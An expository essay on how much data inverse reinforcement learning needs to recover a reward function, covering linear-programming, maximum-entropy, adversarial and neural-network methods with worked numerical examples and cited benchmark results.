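# How much data it takes to learn a reward function from observed dynamics

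## Rewards, dynamics and what counts as a sample

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. An observer watches an agent, such as a driver or a foraging animal, and looks for a way of scoring situations and actions that would explain the agent's behaviour as an attempt to get a high total score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the scores and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Control theorists call the inverse problem inverse optimal control, and it predates both names. Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

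How much data the inference needs depends on which rewards the observer considers, how much the observer already knows about the system's dynamics, and what the observer wants to use the reward for.

### The decision problem and its inverse

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each of H time steps, the agent is in one of S states and takes one of A actions. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, based only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, and the agent tries to maximize the total. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of cars merging onto a congested freeway. The state would hold positions and speeds, the actions include braking and light acceleration, and the reward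 expresses how a driver trades safety against speed. Traffic recordings contain the states and actions but not the reward.

The inverse question in its modern form comes from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed an agent that always takes a best action and characterised every reward under which the observed policy is optimal. For a finite set of states the answer is a set of linear inequalities. Suppose the reward depends on the state alone, and let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under the agent's own actions and Pₐ the table under some other action a. Let γ be a discount factor below 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a,

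(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the agent keeps acting as observed. The inequality therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The immediate reward drops out because it is the same for every action in a given state. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this step from the definition of an optimal policy.

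A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition, and so do many other rewards. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. Their remedy is to choose, from the rewards that satisfy the condition, one that maximises the gap in value between the observed action and the next best (explained in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). A cap keeps the rewards from growing without limit, and a penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. This gives a linear programme that a computer can solve quickly, but the rule is a heuristic for choosing among rewards that are all consistent with the behaviour. For example, if an agent always enters the first of two rooms, the rule without the penalty assigns the first room the highest reward the cap allows and the second room the lowest, however slight the agent's preference is.

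Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms take the whole policy as known. The third learns from a finite set of recorded runs, so it is the first for which the amount of data matters. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the state. The algorithm estimates the observed agent's average score, compares it with the scores of a pool of candidate policies, and chooses the weights that most favour the observed agent over the candidates. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the pool and repeats.

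### Soft-optimal behaviour

A strictly optimal agent shows only which action is best, and watching it for longer does not reveal by how much. Much later work therefore assumes a soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus an entropy bonus weighted by β (beta). Entropy measures how spread out the agent's choices are. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when it takes all actions equally often.

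To find the soft-optimal policy one works backwards from the last step. There the agent has only the immediate reward to consider, and the mixture of actions that maximises average reward plus β times entropy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(s, a)/β). At earlier steps the same calculation holds with the long-run value Q in place of r:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V over next states,

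V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β),

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in s, including the bonus. Cao and colleagues give the same derivation for an infinite-horizon, discounted problem. They show that every action has positive probability, that raising β makes the action probabilities more even, and that the policy approaches the strict maximiser as β shrinks to zero.

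Economists derive the same formula without assuming that the agent chooses at random. They suppose that it optimises exactly but also responds to small random influences that the observer cannot see. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the choice probabilities are the same if those influences follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel. They also point out that one cannot separate the scale of the reward from β using behaviour alone, since doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. The convention is to set β to 1 and read rewards in those units.

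### One choice, a hundred times

The simplest case has one step, one state and two actions. With no future to consider, the model reduces to what statisticians call a logit model. With β = 1, the probability p of the first action satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = r₁ − r₂.

Suppose the agent picks the first action 73 times in 100. The natural estimate of the reward difference is ln(73/27), or about 1.0. To see how far to trust it, write Δ for the difference and k for the number of times in n that the agent picks the first action. The log-likelihood is kΔ − n log(1 + e^Δ), and its curvature with respect to Δ is n p(1 − p) in size. The steeper the likelihood falls away from its peak, the fewer values of Δ fit the record, and in large samples the standard error is one over the square root of the curvature:

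1/√(100 × 0.73 × 0.27) ≈ 0.23.

A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.44. The observer needs four times as many choices to halve its width. With several reward parameters, a table of curvatures, called the information matrix, replaces the single curvature. It measures how strongly behaviour responds to each direction of change in the reward.

Only the difference between the two rewards can be recovered. Rewards of (1, 0) and (6, 5) predict the same 73%, as does any other pair with the same difference. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data from the given setting would single it out, so here the difference is identifiable but the level is not. With more than one step, the ambiguity goes beyond a constant shift, because the log-odds then depend on both the immediate reward and the value of what comes next.

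If the agent instead picks the first action 99 times in 100, the estimate rises to ln 99, about 4.6, and the standard error rises to 1/√(100 × 0.99 × 0.01), about 1.0. The interval then runs from 2.6 to 6.6, or odds from 14 to 1 up to about 700 to 1. (The approximation is crude here because the agent chose the other action only once.) If the agent picks the first action all 100 times, the estimate is infinite. Information about magnitude comes from the agent's lapses, so an agent that rarely lapses provides little of it. At the 99% rate, the observer would need about 2,000 choices to bring the standard error back to 0.23.

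### Expert trajectories, transitions and interactions

Researchers call the observed agent the expert, whether or not it performs the task well. An expert trajectory is one recorded run of the expert's states and actions. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), n is the number of independent expert trajectories.

Each run of H steps also contains H transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed, so n runs yield nH transitions. Van der Laan and colleagues use both units, treating the trajectory as the independent observation and pooling the transitions when they describe a typical step. The transition count is larger, but it is not a better measure of how much an observer knows. Ten runs of 100 steps and 1,000 runs of one step both give 1,000 transitions, but the long runs contain only ten independent starting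 points, and a driver on an empty road may spend most of a run in states where the trade-off of interest doesn't arise. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses another unit, the state-action pairs along one observed chain.

Cao and colleagues show that an observer can use transitions to estimate both the policy, by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the dynamics, by counting where each action leads. Both are harder to estimate when the agent almost always takes the same action in a state. If it takes an alternative action once in 100 visits, the observer has only one observation of what that action does.

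Environment interactions are a separate kind of sample, consisting of transitions that the learner collects itself, by acting or simulating, without the expert. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains a neural network to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and rewards the learner for pairs that pass as the expert's. Ho and Ermon describe the method as quite sample efficient in expert data but not in environment interaction, where it needed about as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts from a known reward. Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions, needs no interaction. "Sample-efficient" in a title can therefore refer to either kind of sample. In *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018), it means few interactions, and explicitly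 not few demonstrations.

Some work counts an interaction with the system and a question to the expert as a single sample. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) defines a sample as a query in which the learner chooses any state, action and time step, and receives a random next state and the action the expert would take in the chosen state. This assumes that the learner can start the system in any state.

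Whether expert demonstrations or the learner's own interactions are harder to get depends on the system. On a physical robot, both are hard to get. A demonstration takes a skilled operator's time, and exploration can break the machine. The Gradient gives the example of an autonomous helicopter, which random exploration would almost certainly crash on the first trial. With an animal, records of expert behavior are scarce. Zheng (2023), in a master's thesis, applied inverse reinforcement learning to the foraging of wild vervet monkeys. An observer in the field can wait for more foraging but cannot place a monkey in a chosen state to see what it would do. The observer cannot forage in its place either, so any interactions have to come from a model of the habitat, and errors in the model carry over into the inferred reward. In a simulator, interactions take only computing time. *Inspiration Learning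 through Preferences* (2018) describes this situation, in which expert examples are scarce but the learner's own are unlimited. A method that uses a million extra interactions to save one expert demonstration is practical in a simulator but not on the helicopter.

### What counts as success

The most literal goal is to recover the reward parameters. The distance between the learned reward and the true one can be a misleading measure of success because, as Arora and Doshi explain, adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal policy. For example, the rewards (1, 0) and (6, 5) are about 7 units apart but give the same optimal policy. Parameter error is meaningful only after the rewards are normalised, such as by setting the reward of a reference action to zero in every state. It also requires a reward class, which is the set of reward functions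 the method can return.

An observer who cares only about matching behaviour can compare the probability of each possible trajectory under the expert's policy and the learned one, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do, or count the states in which the two policies agree. Arora and Doshi object to simple agreement scores because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task while barely changing the score. They prefer to measure the difference in value between the two policies under the true reward, though the experimenter must then know that reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance by this measure even though it may never find the expert's reward.

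Metelli and colleagues instead estimate the feasible reward set, which contains all rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. To succeed, each reward in either the true or the estimated set must be close to some reward in the other.

The most demanding use of a learned reward is transfer, which means choosing or predicting actions under dynamics other than those observed. Cao and colleagues connect it to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules shift when government policy shifts, so a rule fitted to past behaviour fails when a government wants to use it. For example, an agent may prefer the left-hand door because of the room behind it. If someone swaps the rooms, the agent's preference reverses, and a learned reward that is attached to the door itself gives the wrong prediction even though it fitted every earlier choice. Arora and Doshi present transfer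 as a main reason for learning a reward, since a small change in the dynamics can make a copied policy unusable.

### Why the counts do not line up

Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. The two-action agent shows how much this number depends on the definition of accuracy. The counts below are for 95% probability and use the same large-sample approximation as before.

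| Goal | Agent picks first action 73% of the time | Agent picks first action 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward difference to within 0.1 | about 1,950 choices | about 38,800 choices |
| Choice probability to within 0.01 | about 7,600 choices | about 380 choices |

The steadier agent's reward is twenty times harder to learn than the other agent's, but its behaviour is twenty times easier to learn.

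The choice of error scale can hide this difference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight the squared parameter error by the curvature of the fitting loss, so errors in directions that hardly affect behaviour count for little. In the one-step example, this means multiplying the squared standard error by p(1 − p), which gives 0.01 for both agents after 100 choices. The measure is sensible for predicting the agent in its present surroundings, but not for estimating the magnitude itself, because it gives the same value for standard errors of 0.23 and 1.0.

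A guarantee for one goal can be converted into a guarantee for another, but the conversion can require many more samples. Metelli and colleagues show that a guarantee of accuracy ε in the reward becomes a guarantee of order Hε in the value of the resulting policy, because small errors add up over the H steps of a run. Their sample count grows as 1/ε², so reaching accuracy ε in value this way takes of order H² times as many samples as reaching it in the reward, or about 2,500 times as many for a run of 50 steps. This is a worst case, and a method aimed directly at value might need far fewer.

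Two results can also differ in what the learner has to estimate. Metelli and colleagues state their main bounds for an expert whose policy the learner already knows, so the samples are used to learn the dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take the dynamics as given and use samples to learn about the expert. The two sample counts are therefore not directly comparable.

Many guarantees bound error relative to the best reward in the class, not relative to the agent's behaviour. The two are the same when some reward in the class explains the behaviour exactly, and the class is misspecified when none does. Suppose an agent chooses the first action 73% of the time, but the observer allows only reward differences of at most 0.5. The best such reward predicts that the agent will choose the first action 62% of the time. As data accumulate, the estimate converges to that reward and its error relative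 to the class falls to zero, but its prediction remains 11 percentage points too low.

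## The case for neural-network rewards

When a reward class is too small, the most common remedy is to represent the reward with a neural network, a function built from layers of simple units whose connection weights are adjusted to fit data. With enough units, a network can approximate almost any reward. Advocates can point to networks that learned from a handful of expert trajectories, and in some cases from one, even though such a large class would seem to need many observations.

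### Rewards without hand-written features

Earlier methods mostly score a state by a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) lists some that robotics projects had to supply, such as the distance between the ball and the opponent's elbow for table tennis, and indicators for collisions and driving on the grass for highway driving. Choosing such features takes knowledge of the task that an observer may not have. Writing the whole reward by hand is no easier. When Finn and colleagues wrote one for a robot slotting a plate into a dish rack, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate.

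Even with the right features, a weighted sum may be unable to combine them correctly. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) uses a test called Binaryworld to show this. Each cell of a grid is randomly blue or red, and its features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3 × 3 block around it. The cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

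No weighted sum of the colours gives this reward. Averaged over all blocks with k blue cells, a weighted sum changes in a straight line as k goes from 0 to 9, while the true reward is zero up to three, jumps up at four, drops below zero at five and is zero again from six. Judging a block by its similarity to other blocks doesn't work well either, because turning one red cell blue can change a good state into a bad one. A small network can represent the reward exactly. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The function

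(k − 3)₊ − 3(k − 4)₊ + 3(k − 5)₊ − (k − 6)₊

equals 1 at k = 4, −1 at k = 5 and 0 at every other count. Each term is one unit of the kind Wulfmeier and colleagues used, so four units do the work of a table with 2⁹ = 512 entries. That a suitable network exists does not mean that training will find it, but in their experiment it came close. From 128 demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random, a network with two hidden layers reconstructed the reward accurately.

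The advocates' third argument is that a trained network does the same amount of computation for each prediction whether it learned from ten demonstrations or ten thousand. The main flexible alternative in 2015, the Gaussian process, predicts a state's reward from the state's similarity to stored examples. Each prediction takes longer as the number of examples grows, and a complicated reward requires many of them. Wulfmeier and colleagues had in mind robots that keep learning throughout their working lives.

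This saves computation but not data. On a simpler benchmark, the same researchers' network needed more demonstrations than a Gaussian process to do equally well. They expected the difference to stop mattering once robots gathered their own data, but a researcher studying wild monkeys still has to wait for them to forage.

### Matching the expert's visits

Wulfmeier and colleagues extended maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues had introduced in 2008 for rewards that are weighted sums. The model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. When every action has a certain outcome, this is the behaviour of the soft-optimal policy with β = 1. Training repeats five steps:

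1. The network takes the features of every state and returns a reward for each.
2. A solver works backwards through the decision problem to find the soft-optimal policy for those rewards.
3. Starting from the initial state, the algorithm follows that policy forwards and computes how often it is expected to visit each state.
4. It subtracts these expected visits from the expert's average visits.
5. It passes the differences back through the network and adjusts the weights. This is backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks.

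The subtraction in step 4 comes from the log-likelihood. For one trajectory, the log-likelihood is its total reward minus log Z, where Z adds up the exponentiated total rewards of all possible trajectories. Raise the reward of state s slightly. The first term grows in proportion to the number of times the trajectory visits s, and log Z grows in proportion to the number of visits the model expects. Write μ_E(s) for the expert's average visits, μ(s) for the expected visits and θ for the network's weights. The slope of the average log-likelihood L is then

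∂L/∂θ = Σₛ (μ_E(s) − μ(s)) ∂r(s)/∂θ.

Suppose the two options of the agent that picked its first option 73 times in 100 lead to different rooms. An untrained network might give both rooms the same reward, which predicts that the agent will enter each half the time. The observed visit frequency minus the predicted one is +0.23 for the first room and −0.23 for the second, so the update raises the first reward and lowers the second. Training settles when the model also predicts 73%, at a reward difference of about 1.0. If the two rooms have identical input features, however, the two signals cancel, and even a flexible network cannot give the rooms different rewards.

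The older linear method is the special case of a network with a single linear output. Wulfmeier and colleagues also penalise large weights, which discourages extreme rewards.

The calculation uses only the visit counts from the demonstrations, so adding more demonstrations doesn't lengthen a round of training. The slow part is solving the decision problem again in every round. That is easy on a 32 × 32 grid with five actions. But a robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven velocities, and dividing each into only ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states. The solver also needs the transition probabilities, which are rarely known for a robot handling unfamiliar objects.

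### Sampling in place of an exact solution

Finn and colleagues removed both requirements by estimating Z from trajectories that the robot actually runs. They work with a cost, which is the negative of a reward. In terms of the total reward R(τ) of a trajectory τ, their estimate from M sampled trajectories is

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(R(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ),

where q(τ) is the probability density with which the sampling procedure produces τ. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the procedure produces some trajectories more often than others. The update then has the same form as before. It compares the expert's trajectories with a weighted average of the sampled ones, and nobody has to list the states or write down the dynamics.

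The estimate is poor if the samples miss the trajectories with high reward, because those contribute most to Z. The ideal sampler would produce trajectories with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), but that requires the reward the algorithm is trying to learn. Guided cost learning therefore improves the sampler and the reward together. In each round, the robot runs its current controller a few times, and the algorithm adds these runs to a pool of samples. It updates the reward network using the demonstrations and the pool. It then fits linear models of the dynamics to the latest runs and uses them to improve the controller slightly under the new reward. A limit on how much the controller can change in one round keeps it from overfitting to a bad early estimate of the reward.

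The demonstrations also have to go into the pool. Otherwise the network can raise the reward of the demonstrated trajectories indefinitely, because nothing in the estimate of Z would rise with it. Finn and colleagues found that this often happened with small batches.

The researchers tested the method on a real two-armed robot, giving 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by guiding the arm by hand. For the dish rack task, the algorithm used 90 robot runs, and the resulting controller succeeded every time. An earlier sampling method that does not adapt its sampler used 100 runs and never succeeded. The second task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate by camera. With 75 runs for one cup position and 130 for another, the controller succeeded 84.7% of the time on average. A simpler cost function without the hidden layers failed completely. In simulated tasks, the researchers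 trained networks of about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters on only 20 to 32 demonstrations, so the number of weights in a network is evidently a poor guide to the number of demonstrations it needs.

The pouring result is weaker evidence about the reward. When Finn and colleagues trained a new controller on the finished reward, the success rate fell from 84.7% to 34%. They concluded that on hard tasks the learned reward explains the demonstrations only locally. The original controller had succeeded because its reward kept changing to suit the situations it encountered. Thirty demonstrations were therefore enough to produce a good controller but not a reusable reward. In the same test on the dish-rack task, the new controller succeeded 100% of the time.

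### Adversarial methods

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, also from 2016, takes less computation because it doesn't have to find the best policy under each new reward. The learner's reward comes from the discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The drawback, as Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) point out in *f-IRL*, is that when the learner imitates perfectly, the best discriminator returns one half for every pair, which leaves no reward for training another agent.

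Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL (2017), tries to keep the reward by building it into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Here π is the learner's current policy and f is a network. The learner receives log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s, a) − log π(a | s), a reward plus an entropy bonus. When the learner matches the expert and D is one half everywhere, f(s, a) must equal log π(a | s). For a soft-optimal expert with β = 1, log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), which mixes the immediate reward with the value of what follows. AIRL therefore trains another network to account for the long-run value, leaving a reward that depends only on the state.

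Ni and colleagues show that the weights in AIRL's update are right only once the learner already behaves like the expert, so until then the method may be pursuing a different goal from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Their own method, f-IRL, uses a discriminator for a more limited purpose, which is to estimate how much more often the expert visits each state than the learner does. It needs only the expert's states, not the actions. In each round it improves a soft-optimal policy under the current reward, collects runs from that policy, and computes the slope of the mismatch between the expert's visits and the learner's. In one version of the method, the slope is

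−(1/βH) Cov(Σₜ ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ(sₜ), Σₜ ∂r(sₜ)/∂θ),

where ρ_E and ρ are the densities of the expert's and the learner's visits, and the covariance is taken over the learner's runs. Moving against the slope raises the reward of runs that pass through states the expert visits more than the learner. In high-dimensional tasks this signal is weak at first, because the learner hardly ever reaches such states. Ni and colleagues therefore mix expert trajectories into the calculation, at the price of some bias until the two behaviours match.

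These methods use many environment interactions. In one experiment with a simulated two-joint arm, Ni and colleagues trained for 800 rounds, each with 10 runs of 30 steps, or 240,000 transitions. In each round they also simulated 1,000 runs to estimate which states the policy visited, which adds another 24 million transitions. Instead of expert trajectories, they used a formula for where the fingertip should be. Guided cost learning used far fewer interactions, with about a hundred runs on a physical robot.

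### Learning from a single trajectory

The strongest evidence for f-IRL comes from tests on four simulated robots that have to run forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Ni and colleagues trained on 1, 4 or 16 expert trajectories and measured the learner's return (its total reward under the true reward function) as a share of the expert's. The table compares results for one version of f-IRL and for behavioural cloning, averaged over three random seeds.

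| Robot | f-IRL: 1, 4 and 16 trajectories | Behavioural cloning: 1, 4 and 16 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93, 0.90, 0.93 | 0.00, 0.13, 0.16 |
| Walker2d | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.00, 0.05, 0.08 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.94, 0.97, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Ant | 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 | 0.00, 0.22, 0.47 |

Sixteen trajectories gave almost no improvement over one. This is probably partly because a run in these simulators lasts up to 1,000 steps and a steady gait repeats the same stride many times, so a single run covers most of what the expert does. The learner can discover the rest of the robot's dynamics by practising in the simulator, which behavioural cloning cannot do. f-IRL's particular update seems to matter less. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a network reward reached 0.93, 0.88 and 0.95 on the first three robots from one trajectory. It fell well behind only on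 Ant, where it reached 0.54 from one trajectory and 0.81 from sixteen.

Ni and colleagues also ran the test the pouring reward had failed. They discarded the learned policies and trained new ones from scratch on the rewards learned from one trajectory. The new policies reached 0.93 of the expert's return on Hopper, 0.88 on Walker2d, 1.02 on HalfCheetah and 0.82 on Ant. So the learned rewards were enough to train a new policy to run forward, at least with the same body.

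Transfer to a different body worked less well. The researchers learned a reward from a normal ant and used it to train an ant with two legs shrunk and disabled. The return was 141, less than half the 316 for an ant trained on the true reward, but far better than the −30 from copying the original ant's policy. Ni and colleagues prove that f-IRL's reward transfers perfectly if the true reward depends only on the state, the states are sufficiently connected and the fit is exact. The fit is not exact with finite data, and the proof does not establish how many trajectories would make it close enough.

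In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) report results with no environment interaction. Their network returns a probability distribution of rewards for each state and action, described by a mean, a spread and, in some versions, a skew. Training compares the full distributions of total rewards for expert and learner, not just the averages. The algorithm sorts the simulated totals for each from worst to best and penalises the reward wherever the learner's total exceeds the expert's at the same rank. The policy maximises its average over the worst 5% of outcomes plus an entropy bonus.

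That suits the cautious experts in their experiments. In HalfCheetah, for example, running above a certain speed brings a 10% chance of losing 70 points. The returns below are averages over five seeds.

| Robot | 10 trajectories | 5 | 3 | 1 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3540 | 3441 | 3502 | 3238 | 3540 |
| Hopper | 886 | 889 | 893 | 749 | 892 |
| Walker2d | 1526 | 1291 | 1144 | 1152 | 1478 |

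The HalfCheetah figure for ten trajectories needs some care because it is identical to the expert's return in the main comparison, where the method itself scores 3469. Measured against either number, one trajectory retains more than 90% of the performance. On Hopper, performance holds up down to three trajectories and then falls by about 15%. On Walker2d, it has already fallen by a quarter at three, and the results are noisy, with a standard deviation of 759 across seeds at five trajectories. Behavioural cloning from ten trajectories scores 2828 on HalfCheetah, 346 on Hopper and 1321 on Walker2d, where it does as well as the reward-based method does with five. The advantage of learning a reward is clear on Hopper and much smaller on Walker2d.

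Wu and colleagues also tested the method on conventional versions of the tasks, where rewards are not random. On HalfCheetah, it scored 7,779, compared with the expert's 12,175. It scored 11,239 when given as much data as a rival method that uses additional recordings.

All these scores measure behaviour. Researchers can rarely check the reward directly, because nobody knows the true reward outside simulations, but Wu and colleagues found a partial substitute in recordings of mice exploring an arena. They had 159 sequences of movements, such as grooming and sniffing, and simultaneous measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. The average rewards that the network inferred from the movements had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine levels. That is well above zero, but it leaves most of the variation in dopamine unexplained, and dopamine is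 only a proxy for what the animal values.

### Knowledge from outside the demonstrations

A network that learns from one trajectory usually also gets a lot of other information. For f-IRL, the largest source is the simulator. Other methods build assumptions about the task into the training or use something learned elsewhere.

Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in the slope of the cost along a trajectory, which often indicate that the network is fitting noise. The other discourages a cost that rises during a demonstration, since someone placing a dish or pouring almonds makes steady progress towards a goal. Both improved results in their tasks. The second would be a poor choice for modelling an animal that forages and returns to its nest, or any other cyclical behaviour.

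Pretrained features are another source. In the pouring task, Finn and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on camera images from the demonstrations, which required no information about rewards. The reward network then received the positions of a few visual points instead of the image. When they tried to learn costs directly from pixels, they found the problem too underdetermined to succeed. Wulfmeier and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they replaced their prepared features with a raw map of where objects were. A deeper network did nearly as well, but only with more demonstrations. They suggested pretraining on unlabelled data to reduce the number needed.

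Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, use knowledge of ordinary behaviour. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, which in this case are trajectories. They compare a base model, trained on exploratory or low-quality behaviour, with a model trained on an expert's. Suppose that the expert's trajectories are distributed like the base trajectories reweighted by exp(R(τ)). Then

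R(τ) = log p_expert(τ) − log p_base(τ) + a constant.

Diffusion models are convenient for this because they estimate the slopes of log-probabilities. Nuti and colleagues subtract one model's output from the other's and train a reward network whose slope matches the difference. This largely cancels whatever the two kinds of behaviour share, including the robot's physics. They prove that under mild conditions the resulting reward exists and is unique up to a constant.

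Extracting the reward requires no interaction with the environment and no repeated policy training. The method found the correct goals in mazes. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, Nuti and colleagues used the extracted reward to steer the base model, which substantially improved its performance. But the method needs two trained models, so a count of its data should include the recordings of both ordinary and expert behaviour.

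Assumptions about the agent can matter as much as assumptions about the task. Wu and colleagues tested their method with different assumptions about the expert's attitude to risk. On HalfCheetah, where the expert was cautious, the return was 3540 when they assumed strong caution and 445 when they assumed strong risk-seeking. For the mice, they chose a skewed reward distribution because earlier research had found that dopamine signals are skewed. An observer who knew less about the agent would have had to guess these properties or learn them from the demonstrations.

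Meta-learning takes prior knowledge from related tasks. The network first trains on demonstrations of many such tasks, then adapts to a new one using a few demonstrations. The two-action agent illustrates how much data this can save. Suppose that earlier agents of the same kind had reward differences averaging 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. When an agent picks its first option 73% of the time, each choice adds about 0.2 to the curvature of the log-likelihood. Knowledge of the earlier agents adds 1/0.3², or about 11, so it is worth roughly 56 observed choices. If the new agent is unlike the earlier ones, this knowledge pulls the estimate away from the true value, and correcting the error takes a comparable number of choices.

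A language model can also supply the prior knowledge by writing candidate rewards as short computer programs from a description of the task. The demonstrations are then needed only to identify the best candidate. Suppose one program predicts that the agent will choose its first option 73% of the time and another predicts 50%. If the first is right, each choice multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.12 on average, so about 27 choices bring them to 20 to 1. Measuring the reward difference to within 0.1 from scratch takes about 1,950 choices. If no candidate is good, however, more demonstrations will only help identify the least bad one, and the reward will still be misspecified, which is the problem neural networks were meant to avoid.

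## Why flexible rewards usually need many observations

Statistical theory gives no reason to expect a network to learn a useful reward from a single trajectory. A flexible reward class usually needs many observations, for four reasons. First, a large class contains many rewards that fit a small sample by chance. Second, the observer sees the expert's choices but not the rewards behind them. Third, the expert avoids some states, and a flexible reward can take almost any value there. Fourth, an observer who doesn't know the dynamics has to learn them too.

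### Approximation and estimation

The error of a fitted reward has two parts. Approximation error is the misfit of the best reward in the class, and no amount of data removes it. Estimation error arises because the observer chooses a reward using a finite sample and may choose the wrong one. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, state the split for a reward chosen by maximum likelihood. Its average log-likelihood falls short of the true reward's by at most

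(shortfall of the best reward in the class) + 2 × (largest sampling error in the class).

Sampling error here means the difference between a reward's average log-likelihood in the sample and in unlimited data. The factor of 2 appears because the chosen reward may fit the sample better than it would fit unlimited data, while the best reward may fit the sample worse. Enlarging the class lowers the approximation error but adds more rewards that could fit the sample well by chance.

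How steep this trade-off is depends on the number of inputs. Suppose the reward is a function of D inputs, each between 0 and 1, with smoothness s, which roughly means that it has s well-behaved derivatives. (Here s is a number, not a state.) Cut the space of inputs into cells of width h and fit a separate polynomial in each. Within a cell the polynomial can match the function to within about h^s, so the squared approximation error is about h^(2s). There are h^(−D) cells, and estimating the coefficients for each one from n noisy observations adds about 1/n to the average squared error, or h^(−D)/n in total. The two errors are equal when h = n^(−1/(2s+D)), which gives a squared error of order

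n^(−2s/(2s+D)).

This is the classical rate, and statisticians have proved that no method can beat it for every function of that smoothness.

If s = 2 and the target squared error is 0.1, the cells need a width of about 0.56, ignoring constants, however many inputs there are. About three cells fill the space when D = 2, and about 100,000 when D = 20. Each cell needs about ten observations, so the total is about 32 for two inputs and about a million for twenty.

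The rate assumes that the observer sees the function's values directly, with some noise. In inverse reinforcement learning, this would mean seeing a noisy measurement of the reward at each visited state, so the rate is an optimistic starting point.

In an early example of estimation error, Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, fitted a five-layer network to trajectories from a 5 × 5 grid with known transitions. The correlation between the learned and true rewards did not rise steadily as they added trajectories, which they attributed to the large network overfitting. During training, the likelihood kept improving while the accuracy of the reward peaked, fell and then levelled off. They suggest stopping early, but an observer who doesn't know the true reward can't see when its accuracy peaks. The observer can check the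 likelihood of held-out trajectories, but that measures how well the reward predicts behaviour, which may be best at a different point in training.

### Choices in place of rewards

A sufficiently flexible reward can explain any soft-optimal behaviour perfectly, and trivially. Set r(s, a) = log π(a | s), with β = 1. The exponentials of these rewards add up to 1 in every state, so the value V is zero everywhere and the soft-optimal policy is the observed one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this solution. All the other rewards that fit have the form

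r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + c(s) − γ × (the average of c over next states),

where c can be any bounded function of the state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that inverse reinforcement learning over rewards of the form β log p (the trivial solution), where p ranges over a class of policies, is equivalent to behavioural cloning over the same policies. This holds for finite samples too, so knowing the dynamics saves no data in this case. Inverse reinforcement learning can do better than cloning only if the reward class, or the way of searching it, rules some policies out.

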